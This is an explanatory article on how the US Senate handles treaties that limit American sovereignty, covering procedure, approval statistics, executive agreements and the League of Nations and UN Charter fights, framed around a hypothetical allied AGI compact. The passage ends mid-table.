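# The US Senate's record on treaties that limit American sovereignty, and what it implies for an AGI agreement with allies

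## How does the United States become bound by an international agreement?

Under the Constitution, the President can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Senators have used that rule to keep the country out of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace, and out of a worldwide ban on nuclear test explosions. They have also approved treaties that place strong obligations on the country, including the Charter of the United Nations and the treaty behind NATO, the military alliance with Canada and much of Europe.

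This record bears on a newer debate over whether the United States should share its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) with allies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans at almost all economically relevant mental work. An allied AGI compact is a hypothetical binding agreement in which the United States would share with allies some control over AGI, or some of the gains from it. The Senate would almost certainly have to vote on a commitment this large, as a treaty or as a statute, and no senator has yet voted on one. The closest evidence of how senators would treat it is how they treated earlier agreements that limited the country's freedom of action.

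### From signature to ratification

In international law, any binding agreement between countries is a treaty. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for agreements that the President makes with the Senate's advice and consent under Article II of the Constitution, and they call these Article II treaties. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, delegates from small states wanted the Senate to hold the treaty power because each state has an equal say there. They were also used to a high threshold for approval, since under the Continental Congress, which governed before the Constitution, a treaty needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states to take effect.

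The President chooses and instructs the negotiators, and an American official signs the finished text. Signature alone does not make the United States a party. The Secretary of State then submits the text to the President, who may send it to the Senate with a letter asking for advice and consent, but does not have to. President Bill Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, because he saw no chance of approval, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Article II*.

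The Senate refers every treaty, whatever its subject, to its Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report the treaty to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing, and it has no deadline. A bill dies when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. If the committee has reported a treaty and the full Senate has not finished with it when the Congress ends, the treaty goes back to the committee, which has to report it again.

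Once the committee has reported a treaty, the majority leader schedules it for consideration by the full Senate. Senators may first amend the treaty's text, though they usually agree to skip that stage. They then debate and vote on a resolution of ratification, which may attach conditions to their consent. Amendments and conditions need only a simple majority, but the resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting.

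The President ratifies treaties, as Arthur Rynearson, who used to draft treaty conditions for senators, explained in the U.S. Senate's *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*. Newspapers often write that the Senate does, but its role is to consent, and the President may decline to ratify even after it has. If he goes ahead, he signs an instrument of ratification. For a treaty between two countries, the governments exchange these instruments. For a larger treaty, each government deposits its own with a body such as the United Nations, and the treaty enters into force once enough governments have done so.

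A treaty that requires money or new criminal offences also needs a statute, passed by both houses of Congress, before it has any effect inside the country. This requirement has caused disputes since the 1790s. After the Senate approved Jay's Treaty with Britain in 1795, opponents in the House of Representatives tried to block its funding, and the House approved it only narrowly.

### Thirty-four senators

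With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Every state has two senators regardless of its population, so the senators from 17 states are enough to do this. Slightly fewer votes are needed when some senators are absent. The Treaty of Versailles, which contained the League's founding charter, failed its last vote in March 1920 with 49 senators in favour and 35 against. It needed 56 of the 84 votes cast. A United Nations treaty on the rights of people with disabilities came closer in December 2012. The Forward's *Where Human Rights Treaties Go To Die* gives the vote as 61 to 38, with every Democrat and eight Republicans in favour. It needed 66.

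Public defeats like these are rare. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), prepared for the Foreign Relations Committee, found that the Senate has more often not voted on treaties that lacked support. They stayed in the committee, sometimes for many years, until a President withdrew them or a later agreement replaced them. Senators have good reason to prefer this, because a lost vote embarrasses the American negotiators, makes the country look divided and damages relations with the other governments.

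The President may also want to avoid a vote. In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, Senate support was probably too weak for approval. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and senators never voted on it. The 34 senators needed to block a treaty therefore seldom have to vote against it, because it is enough for the majority leader or the President to believe there are that many opponents.

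### Conditions on consent

The Senate can approve a treaty as it stands, reject it, or approve it on conditions, usually in the form of reservations, understandings and declarations. For example, senators could attach conditions to a treaty that obliges each party to let foreign inspectors board its fishing vessels.

- A reservation would change what the United States accepts: "The United States does not accept boarding within its own territorial waters."
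- An understanding would fix the meaning of a term and leave the duty alone: "The United States understands 'fishing vessel' to exclude boats used for sport."
- A declaration would give the Senate's position on a matter that the treaty raises: "American courts may not enforce this treaty until Congress passes a statute to carry it out."

Reservations can change a central part of a military rule. When the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right of the United States to use them where doing so would reduce harm to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022).

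The President must accept the Senate's conditions or leave the treaty unratified. Other governments can object to a reservation, but a year's silence ordinarily counts as acceptance, and an objection does not usually stop the treaty from taking effect. Changing the treaty's text is much harder, because the President has to reopen negotiations with every other party.

Conditions can win over a doubtful senator, but they can also defeat a treaty, since a simple majority is enough to attach them. In the 1820s, senators from slave states attached amendments to a treaty with Britain against the African slave trade, intending to make it unacceptable to the British. More recently, tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil never entered into force because either the President or the other government would not accept the Senate's reservations.

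### The other routes

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) cites an estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country without the two-thirds Senate vote that an Article II treaty requires. Besides such a treaty, a President has three main ways to bind the country.

| Route | Votes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present (67 if all attend) | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
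| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement on trade, 2020 |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Vietnam Peace Agreement, 1973 |
| Non-binding commitment | None | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |

A congressional-executive agreement is a binding agreement that Congress authorises in advance, or approves afterwards, by ordinary statute. It can succeed where a treaty has failed in the Senate. In 1844 the Senate voted 35 to 16 against a treaty to annex Texas. The next year Congress annexed Texas by a resolution that needed only a majority in each house.

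Passing an agreement as a bill is now harder in the Senate because of the filibuster, the practice of holding up a bill by refusing to end debate, which takes 60 votes to overcome. Axios' *Why Trump's push to kill the filibuster could haunt Republicans* (2025) reports that Republicans held 53 seats, so a bill with their full support needed seven votes from the other side, while a treaty would have needed fourteen. Congress has at times passed a statute limiting debate on future trade agreements so that they avoid the filibuster. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure that the Daily Herald describes, also avoids it, but only for measures that fit complicated budget rules. It might work for an agreement's funding, but it is poorly suited to rules of conduct or inspections.

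The 60-vote requirement is also only a Senate practice, and a majority of senators could end it. President Donald Trump has pressed them to do so. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had answered that there were not enough votes. In August, Roll Call's *The not so secret filibuster society* (2026) quoted Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, who estimated that "25 or 30" colleagues oppose the change but will not say so. The two-thirds rule for treaties is in the Constitution, so no Senate majority can remove it.

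The President makes a sole executive agreement on his own constitutional authority. The Supreme Court has accepted such agreements for settling financial claims between countries, but the sparse case law suggests that they cannot override an earlier act of Congress. A later President can also generally drop one on his own authority. Another kind of executive agreement rests on a treaty the Senate has already approved, as many arrangements under the North Atlantic Treaty do, and it needs no new Senate vote either. Presidents and senators have sometimes disagreed over what an existing treaty authorizes.

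A non-binding commitment creates no legal duty, though it may carry political weight. In the Helsinki Accords, 35 nations made pledges on borders and human rights that no court could enforce. Bradley notes in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* that new congressional reporting rules took effect in September 2023. They cover non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, but Mulligan points out that they exempt those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

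The President initially decides which route an agreement takes, and the courts have largely stayed out of it. When opponents of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question, which judges could not settle. The State Department considers eight factors when choosing a route, including how far an agreement involves "commitments or risks affecting the nation as a whole", what the country has done in similar cases, and what Congress prefers.

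The President has less freedom to make military agreements on his own. Mutual defence pacts and most arms control agreements go to the Senate as treaties by custom. A 1961 law, as amended, also generally bars him from committing the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. But in consenting to several arms control treaties, the Senate declared that it would consider agreements imposing such limits only as treaties. Whether an advanced AI system counts as an armament under the 1961 law is an open question. If it does, an agreement that capped American military AI would need either the votes of 67 senators or a statute.

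### What an agreement costs

Sovereignty cost is the freedom of action a state gives up by joining an agreement. The state may have to limit its conduct, allow outside inspection, share or delegate decisions, or make payments. A treaty may involve one or all of these.

Article I of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits the parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The United States kept its right to test underground, and the article gave foreign inspectors no access to American territory. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, does allow foreign inspections on American territory. Under Article IX, any party may request an inspection of any facility in another party's territory to clear up a suspected breach.

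Shared decisions limit American sovereignty to different degrees. Under a series of treaties with Mexico, a joint commission makes decisions about the boundary and shared rivers, but the United States can veto each one. A clause that sends disputes to an international tribunal limits sovereignty more, because the tribunal can rule against the United States. The Senate commonly attaches a reservation rejecting such clauses.

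Under Article 17 of the United Nations Charter, members pay the organisation's expenses in shares set by the General Assembly, where the United States has one vote. Senators watch such costs closely, even with allies. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, the U.S. Senate (2022) consented on condition that the President first certify that their entry would not raise the American percentage share of NATO's common budgets.

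Senators can use reservations to reduce some limits on sovereignty more easily than others. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. The United States has not ratified the Convention, but its executive branch regards it as largely a statement of customary law. A tribunal clause is often a side provision that the treaty can work without, while inspection in an arms control treaty may be the reason other governments signed. A reservation could not remove shared control from a compact whose purpose was to share control, so senators who objected to shared control would have to accept it or vote no.

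## How often has the Senate refused or shelved a treaty?

The Senate seldom votes a treaty down. According to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*, the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21 by 1999, an approval rate of about 99%. That count predates the failure of the disabilities treaty in December 2012 and leaves out treaties that never came to a vote.

The number of rejections depends on what one counts, because the Senate has later approved some treaties it first voted down. In June 1978 it voted 49 to 32 for a tax treaty with Britain, short of the required two-thirds, then reconsidered and approved it 82 to 5 four days later. In 1983 the Senate voted down two linked protocols on airline liability. It approved the one on baggage and cargo in 1998, after separating it from the more contentious one on deaths and injuries, which it later sent back to the President. The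 Congressional Research Service counts only five treaties in the twentieth century that the Senate both defeated and returned to the President, including the Treaty of Versailles.

### Waiting without a vote

Treaties that never reach a vote are harder to count. Senators can pass a resolution returning a treaty to the President, and they tend to do this in batches. In October 2000 they returned 17 treaties, including SALT II, which Carter had submitted 21 years earlier. Batches in 1937, 1947 and 1952 included treaties from as far back as 1910, according to a manual of Senate procedure from the government's printing office. These returns are a poor measure of opposition. Senators returned a fishing treaty with Canada in 1981 because it lacked support, but the Congressional Research Service describes many returns as housekeeping to clear away treaties that are obsolete or that later agreements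 have replaced.

Other treaties stay with the Foreign Relations Committee. A labour convention on the right to organise, which President Harry Truman submitted in 1949, was still on the committee's *Treaties* list in 2006. The Genocide Convention was pending from 1949 until 1986, and the committee reported it favourably five times before the Senate approved it. Minor treaties can be pending for years too. Tax agreements with Hungary and Luxembourg, which reached the Senate in 2009 or 2010, were still on the committee's *Treaties* page in January 2017. In 2026 Legis1, a congressional news service, reported dozens of pending treaties but gave no exact figure.

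The Congressional Research Service points out that some treaties stay in committee because no senator with time to spare takes an interest in them. A long wait therefore does not prove that senators object.

The best estimate of how many treaties fail to get through comes from *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), by the political scientists Kelley and Pevehouse. It examined treaties among several countries that had needed the Senate's consent since 1967. A quarter of those the United States signed never completed the process. The rest took about two years on average to reach the Senate and another two to be ready for the President's ratification. An urgent treaty can move much faster. The United States signed protocols admitting new members to NATO in March 2003, and the Senate approved them that May.

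The failure rate is about 1% for treaties that the Senate decided by a vote, and 25% for the multilateral treaties that Kelley and Pevehouse followed from signature. The gap is only a rough guide to how much the voting record leaves out, because the two figures cover different periods and different treaties. The 25% also includes treaties that a President never sent to the Senate.

### Fewer treaties, more executive agreements

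The Congressional Research Service also counted how many agreements the United States concluded as treaties and how many as executive agreements. The shares in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Period | Treaties | Executive agreements | Treaties as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1839 | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| 1839–1889 | 215 | 238 | 47% |
| 1889–1939 | 524 | 917 | 36% |
| 1939–1989 | 702 | 11,698 | 6% |
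| 1990–1999 | 249 | 2,857 | 8% |

Executive agreements make up about 94% of the total in its yearly figures for 1945 to 1999. Roll Call reports a similar share, 95%, from a 2015 paper by Clemson political scientist Jeffrey Peake on agreements that the George W. Bush and Obama administrations negotiated.

Presidents signed about a third more treaties in the fifty years after 1939 than in the fifty years before, while executive agreements increased almost thirteenfold. The United States had many more governments to deal with, and new subjects to negotiate, such as atomic energy and satellites. Executive agreements were easier to conclude, and senators largely accepted them because sending every agreement to the Senate would have overwhelmed it or made its approval a formality.

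The Senate approved the UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty in the 1940s, but after 1955, for the rest of the Cold War, Presidents made most new military and security commitments through executive agreements, non-binding understandings or public statements rather than treaties. Arms control was the only political or military field in which they still mainly used treaties. Few recent treaties therefore resemble a binding pact with allies on a militarily important technology.

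Many of the treaties that remained were routine. The Senate approved 27 in 1993–94, 37 in 1995–96, and 52 in each of the next two Congresses. On 21 October 1998, in the closing minutes of a Congress, it approved 30 treaties with a single vote, and on 18 October 2000 it approved 33 by asking senators to stand and be counted. Those two days account for more than half of the 104 approvals from 1997 to 2000. Many concerned extradition, tax or cooperation between prosecutors. The Senate that approved 52 treaties in 1999–2000 also rejected the nuclear test ban, so a large number of approvals does not necessarily mean the Senate will accept a major limit on American power.

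Approvals have since fallen sharply. *An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice* (2014) found that the United States joined a record 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s, but only 62 from 2000 to 2009. *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump* (Bromund, 2019) reports that Trump completed six treaties of all kinds in his first two years in office, one fewer than Obama in his last two.

The Senate approved a tax treaty with Chile in June 2023, more than ten years after receiving it. In August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page listed no later approvals. The page is incomplete, though. For example, it omits the 2022 vote to admit Finland and Sweden to NATO, so there may have been later approvals that it doesn't list.

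Presidents have also sent the Senate very few treaties to approve. The same page lists only three submissions since January 2023: sea boundaries with Cuba and Mexico, a United Nations agreement on wildlife in the high seas, and legal cooperation with the United Arab Emirates. The last arrived on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump returned to office, and the page lists nothing from his second term. The low number of approvals under him is therefore weak evidence of what today's senators would accept.

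### Why treaties stall

Peake connects the recent delays with party polarisation. He found that most of the treaties Bush and Obama sent to the Senate stalled without a committee or floor vote. The link to polarisation is plausible because treaties need a two-thirds vote and neither party has held 67 seats in recent decades, so a President needs votes from the other party. But Presidents also came to rely even more on executive agreements as polarisation grew, and the two trends alone cannot establish how much one caused the other.

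In a 2009 study summarised by Kelley and Pevehouse, Krutz and Peake tested the effect of ideology more directly, using scores that place each senator on an ideological scale. They found that a third of the senators, or the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee alone, could block a treaty if their views were far enough from it. This is consistent with the Senate's rules, which let a chair hold up a treaty without persuading anyone, by declining to schedule a hearing.

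Some treaties stall even though they have enough support. Kelley and Pevehouse cite the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on dangerous chemicals, which did not advance despite the backing of both Democratic and Republican committee chairs. They argue that the reason is opportunity cost, the value of what senators could otherwise do with the time. The Senate has few free hours after its required business, and voters seldom reward a senator for a treaty. A small group of opponents can raise the opportunity cost by threatening a long debate.

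The debate over START I, a 1991 agreement with the Soviet Union to cut long-range nuclear weapons, shows how a few opponents can take up the Senate's time. Senate leaders wanted to finish before Congress adjourned in October 1992 and feared that opponents would use up the remaining days, so they held a vote to limit debate, which passed 87 to 6. Six senators could not have defeated the treaty, but the leaders still had to set aside up to 30 hours for it. They thought a nuclear weapons agreement was worth that time, but they might not have done the same for a convention on pesticides.

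To test the idea, Kelley and Pevehouse statistically modelled the President's decision to send a treaty to the Senate and the Senate's decision to approve it. Presidents were less likely to send a treaty when they had more support in Congress, the opposite of what the usual view, that opposing votes are the obstacle, predicts. The reason may be that a President with a friendly Congress would rather use it to pass domestic laws. That would also explain why scarce floor time held treaties back most when the President's support was strongest.

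This evidence covers treaties in general, most of which attract little public attention. An allied AGI compact would be among the most prominent agreements the Senate had ever considered, so a lack of floor time alone probably wouldn't stop it. The finding still matters for timing, because a President whose party has just won a large majority might have the best chance of approval but the least wish to spend the year on a treaty.

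### The selection problem

A deeper flaw in the approval rate is that Presidents choose which treaties to send to the Senate. A President who expects to lose usually holds the treaty back, because submitting it means endorsing it in public, and his reputation suffers if it stalls. The Senate therefore votes mostly on treaties that were already expected to pass.

Suppose the United States negotiates 100 treaties. Sixty are routine, and senators would approve all of them. The other 40 limit American freedom of action, and senators would approve 16 and refuse 24. White House staff count likely votes before sending a treaty to the Senate. They foresee 22 of the 24 refusals and hold those treaties back, but the other two go to the Senate and fail.

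| | Negotiated | Senators would approve | Put to a vote | Approved | Approval rate on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine treaties | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Treaties that limit freedom of action | 40 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| All treaties | 100 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 97% |

The record would show that the Senate approved 97% of all treaties and 89% of those that limited the country's freedom, but senators were willing to accept only 40% of the limiting treaties. If the staff had foreseen all 24 refusals, the recorded approval rate would have been 100%, even though senators would have been no more willing to accept the treaties.

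In 1995 President Clinton wanted to send the Senate the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and 26 cosponsors introduced a resolution urging him not to. These 27 declared opponents were seven short of the 34 needed to block the treaty. Clinton did not submit it, so it appears in no count of rejections.

Supporters of the disabilities treaty misjudged its chances in the Senate. *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, an account from inside the Foreign Relations Committee's offices, describes the treaty's 2012 defeat as a shock. The committee's chairman, John Kerry, had expected it to pass quickly, and the former Republican leader Bob Dole had come to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to see it approved. Most public defeats come from errors like this one, so they reflect bad forecasts as much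 as the Senate's objections.

Not every missing treaty was refused, though. Some would have passed if anyone had found the time. As a senator, Barack Obama signed a letter urging Bush to submit a convention on tobacco control, but six years into Obama's own presidency it was still at the State Department. Negotiators also adjust their terms to suit the Senate, sometimes with senators present as observers. A high approval rate partly reflects these adjustments, which gives some reason for optimism about any agreement whose drafters do the same.

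### What about twenty agreements can show

Arms control is the best area for studying the effect of selection, because most of its agreements limit American weapons or forces and still go to the Senate. Between the mid-1950s and 2015 the United States signed around 20 such agreements. The Senate voted down one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. On three other occasions it did not vote on a treaty it would probably have rejected. The failure rate is about 5% counting only the lost vote and about 20% counting all four.

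Twenty agreements are too few to give a precise failure rate. Even if each had the same chance of failing, independently of the others, four failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Those assumptions are generous, because the same senators and Presidents decided several of these cases, and an agreement with Moscow in 1972 has little in common with a worldwide ban in 1999. The data cannot support using 20% as the chance that an allied AGI compact would fail, and they include no agreement of that kind.

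There are also too few cases to separate one cause from another statistically. Suppose seven conditions might matter, such as whether the President's party controls the Senate, whether military leaders support the treaty, and whether foreigners may inspect American sites. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, and the record would contain at most 20 of them. Several conditions tend to occur together, which makes their effects even harder to tell apart.

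Comparing individual cases closely can show more. A single approval disproves the claim that senators never accept intrusive foreign inspection. If two treaties met the same obstacle and had different outcomes, the obstacle was not decisive by itself. Helms, for example, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee when the Senate approved the ban on chemical weapons in 1997 and when it rejected the ban on nuclear tests in 1999, and he opposed both treaties.

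## Why did the Senate refuse the League of Nations but approve the UN Charter and NATO?

In the thirty years after the First World War, the Senate considered three agreements on when the United States would defend other countries. It rejected the League of Nations in 1919 and 1920, then approved the UN Charter in 1945 and the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 by large majorities. In between, negotiators changed what the United States was promising, and Presidents changed how they dealt with senators.

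### What Article 10 required

The League's charter, the Covenant, was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, which President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, negotiated in Paris in 1919. The Covenant's core provision, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*, was Article 10, in which members undertook "to respect and preserve as against external aggression" each other's territory and political independence. If a country attacked a member, the League's Council would advise the others on how to meet this duty. The United States would have a permanent seat on the Council and could block advice it disliked, because the Council generally needed unanimity. But the treaty itself imposed the duty, whether or not the Council gave advice.

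If the United States had joined the League and a neighbour had invaded Poland in 1925, Congress could still have refused to declare war. But the United States would already have promised to preserve Poland's territory, and refusing might have broken that promise. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, thought this took the real decision away from Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. He asked Americans whether they would put their soldiers and sailors "at the disposition of other nations".

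Other Republicans had further objections. Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, wrote to Lodge of the "vast and incalculable obligation" in Article 10. Members could withdraw on two years' notice if they had met their obligations, but Root warned in his *Letter of the Honorable Elihu Root to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge* that a mere accusation of a breach might let the Council keep the United States in indefinitely. Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa objected to guaranteeing borders that the peace conference had only just drawn. He expected 25 years of turbulence in south-eastern Europe and doubted that all of its new states should survive.

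Wilson thought he had already answered most of these objections. He told the Foreign Relations Committee in August 1919 that he had taken senators' earlier concerns back to Paris and that the other governments had accepted every American suggestion (U.S. Senate, 1919). The revised Covenant protected the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas, as well as domestic matters and the right to withdraw. It did not change Article 10, which Wilson called a moral obligation rather than a legal one. William Borah, a Republican from Idaho, was not reassured. He argued that once an American delegate had joined a League decision to send troops, Congress would keep only "the bare technical right to refuse" and would not dare to use it.

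### Ninety-six senators

Republicans held the Senate by 49 seats to 47. Historians usually sort its members into four groups, and Margulies (1990), in *Senate Moderates in the League of Nations Battle*, adds eight Republicans he calls moderates. The table's figures for Wilson's supporters and the strong reservationists are each party's total minus its other groups.

| Group | Senators | Position |
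|---|---|---|
| Wilson's supporters | Up to 45 Democrats | Approve the treaty unchanged |
| Mild reservationists | 10 Republicans | Approve with limited reservations |
| Moderates | 8 Republicans | Between the mild and strong reservationists |
| Strong reservationists | About 17 Republicans, led by Lodge | Approve with strict reservations |
| Irreconcilables | 14 Republicans and 2 Democrats | Reject the treaty in any form |

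The 16 irreconcilables, who opposed the League in any form, were too few to block the treaty, which took 33 votes. The other 80 senators, well more than the 64 needed if everyone voted, were willing to accept the League in some form, but they disagreed about which form. If Wilson had won over every mild reservationist and every moderate without losing a Democrat, he would have had 63 votes, one short.

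### Four votes on one treaty

Wilson had early warning of opposition in the Senate. In March 1919 Lodge presented a resolution criticising the draft Covenant, backed by 37 senators and senators-elect, more than enough to block the treaty.

The best chance of a compromise came that summer. On 30 and 31 July seven Republicans, including Cummins, drafted four mild reservations covering Article 10, the Monroe Doctrine, domestic questions and withdrawal. On Article 10 they asked only for a statement that Congress kept its right to declare war. When Gilbert Hitchcock, who was leading the Democrats, asked Wilson what he thought, Margulies reports, Wilson still refused reservations. He had assured British and French leaders that the Senate would approve the treaty, feared that other countries would make their own demands, and suspected that Lodge would answer any concession by asking for more.

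Wilson appealed to the public instead. He travelled more than eight thousand miles in September and gave forty speeches, then suffered a severe stroke on 2 October. By then the committee had written a much tougher reservation on Article 10. On 15 November the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time in its history, according to the U.S. Senate.

Lodge's resolution of ratification had 14 reservations, which *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919) sets out in full. The second freed the United States from any duty to protect another country under Article 10, or to use force under any part of the treaty, unless Congress voted for it in that case. Others made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations if it left the League, kept immigration and tariffs outside the League's authority, and required Congress to approve American payments. American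 ratification would take effect only if three of the four main allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) accepted the reservations in writing.

The day before the vote, Wilson wrote to Hitchcock that the resolution amounted to "the nullification of the treaty" and that he hoped the treaty's friends would vote against the resolution. Most Democrats did. Senators then agreed, 63 to 30, to reconsider, and voted again on the same text before voting on the treaty without reservations.

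| Date | Version | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919 | The same, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

Porter McCumber of North Dakota was the only Republican who supported the treaty without reservations, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*. Finch (1920) notes in *The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* that nobody offered that version again in March.

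Senators from both parties spent two weeks in January 1920 looking for a compromise, without success. Cummins and 13 other Republicans then refused to accept any change to the reservation on Article 10. On 8 March Wilson again told Democrats to reject all but the mildest reservations, and this time many ignored him. The Hokitika Guardian's *Ratification Defeated* (1920) gives the final split as 21 Democrats and 28 Republicans in favour, and 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans against. If seven of those 23 Democrats had voted in favour, the Senate would have consented.

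### Sovereignty or Wilson's refusal to compromise?

The votes on individual reservations are good evidence that sovereignty mattered. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*, a roll-call record, shows that senators adopted the Article 10 reservation in March 1920 by 56 to 26, a majority of more than two-thirds. They also adopted a reservation on voting power by 57 to 20, according to Voteview. Britain, its self-governing dominions and India had six votes between them in the League's Assembly, and senators refused to let the United States be bound by decisions in which one empire had more votes than it did.

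Yet most senators would not go much further. A proposal to refuse any military obligation under any article lost by 57 to 16, although some of the 57 were Democrats who opposed all reservations. Borah's proposal to reject Article 10 had lost by 68 to 18 in November. Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight* concludes that most of Wilson's opponents accepted League membership but disagreed with him about the conditions, so isolationism did not defeat the treaty.

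The same article assigns Wilson "great responsibility" for the outcome, and the Council on Foreign Relations believes the treaty would probably have passed if he had compromised. His defenders could reply that the reservations left little to approve. Senator Joseph Robinson, a Democrat, told the Senate that they destroyed the League's most important provision, and that Japan would certainly reject the reservation about its rights in the Chinese province of Shantung. But Japan's consent was not essential, because only three of the four allies had to accept the reservations. The Senate rejected Borah's attempt to require all four by 63 to 25. Britain and France had indicated that they would accept.

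Lodge's motives are harder to judge. He detested Wilson and may have written conditions that he expected Wilson to refuse, but he and most Republicans voted for the treaty with those conditions attached.

Objections to Article 10 were the main reason the treaty as Wilson wanted it fell 23 votes short. The version with reservations fell seven votes short in March because Wilson kept enough Democrats from supporting it. President Profiles' *The treaty fight in the United States, 1919–1920* argues that Wilson would have refused to ratify that version even if the Senate had approved it.

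Article 10, the promise Wilson defended, meant less than he or Lodge supposed. Canada proposed removing it. *The Charter of the United Nations and the Lodge Reservations* (1947) quotes a 1938 League report, which found that members had treated the article as little more than a general principle.

### A promise to France and a seat at the World Court

Wilson had also signed a much narrower promise to come to France's aid, which applied only if Germany attacked without provocation. France's military commander, Ferdinand Foch, wanted to hold the line of the Rhine against another German invasion. Britain and the United States each promised aid to persuade the French government to give up that demand. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *A Mad President Breaks the Atlantic Alliance* (2025) describes these promises as the first Atlantic alliance.

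Wilson sent this agreement to the Senate on 29 July 1919, 19 days after he sent the Treaty of Versailles. The Office of the Historian's *Status of the Treaties of the Conference* records that the Senate never considered it and returned it to the State Department in February 1935. The British and American promises to France depended on each other, so neither took effect.

Nobody can tell from this how senators would have voted. Some critics of the League liked the idea of defending France. Cummins, for example, supported protection against Germany in the same speech in which he attacked Article 10. But according to Voteview, senators voted 46 to 31 in November 1919 against a five-year commitment to help France keep Alsace-Lorraine, which it had recovered from Germany. The commitment was proposed as an amendment to one of Lodge's reservations, so senators who wanted to protect the reservation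 had a reason to vote no whatever they thought of France. The agreement to defend France may have failed mainly because it arrived alongside a larger and more divisive treaty. If so, any narrow agreement that a President presents as part of a bigger plan would face the same risk.

The World Court in The Hague, formally the Permanent Court of International Justice, required much less of its members. It heard disputes between countries that agreed to bring them. In January 1926 the Senate approved joining by 76 to 17, but on five conditions. The other members would not fully accept the one that limited the court's power to give advisory opinions. Negotiators worked out a compromise, and President Franklin Roosevelt asked the Senate to approve it.

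On 29 January 1935, the Senate voted 52 to 36 for the World Court protocol, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats, so the President's party could have approved it alone. Charles Coughlin, a priest with a huge radio audience, and William Randolph Hearst's newspapers had campaigned against the court, and opponents flooded senators with telegrams. The defeat is evidence that senators do not decide only by how much sovereignty a treaty gives up. The protocol would have limited American sovereignty very little, and it lost because opponents cared about it more than supporters did.

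### What had changed by 1945

The Senate approved the UN Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 to 2, less than four weeks after President Harry Truman submitted it. The Second World War was a major reason for this support. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, many Americans concluded that staying out of the League had been a mistake.

The Roosevelt administration also involved senators early, whereas Wilson had taken no Republican leaders to Paris. In 1943 Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, brought the Senate a resolution in favour of joining an international authority to keep the peace. *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States* (Connally, 1943) specified that the country would do so "through its constitutional processes". The Senate adopted a version of the resolution by 85 to 5. In 1945 Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican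 on the committee, went to the San Francisco conference as delegates and helped to negotiate the Charter they later defended in the Senate.

The Charter also left out the Covenant's general promise, in Article 10, to preserve every member's territory. Under Chapter VII, members must carry out enforcement measures only after the Security Council decides on them, and Article 27 lets any of the five permanent members, including the United States, veto such a decision. The League's Council had also needed unanimity, but an American vote there could only have blocked advice about a duty that Article 10 had already created, while a veto in the Security Council could prevent the duty from arising. Members were to provide troops only under later agreements, which each country would ratify by its own procedures, and no country has ever concluded one.

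In July 1945 Vandenberg told senators what the country had kept. His list closely matches the reservations of 1920.

| Subject | Lodge's reservations | The Charter, as Vandenberg described it |
|---|---|---|
| Using force | Only if Congress votes for it in each case | No part in sanctions without American consent |
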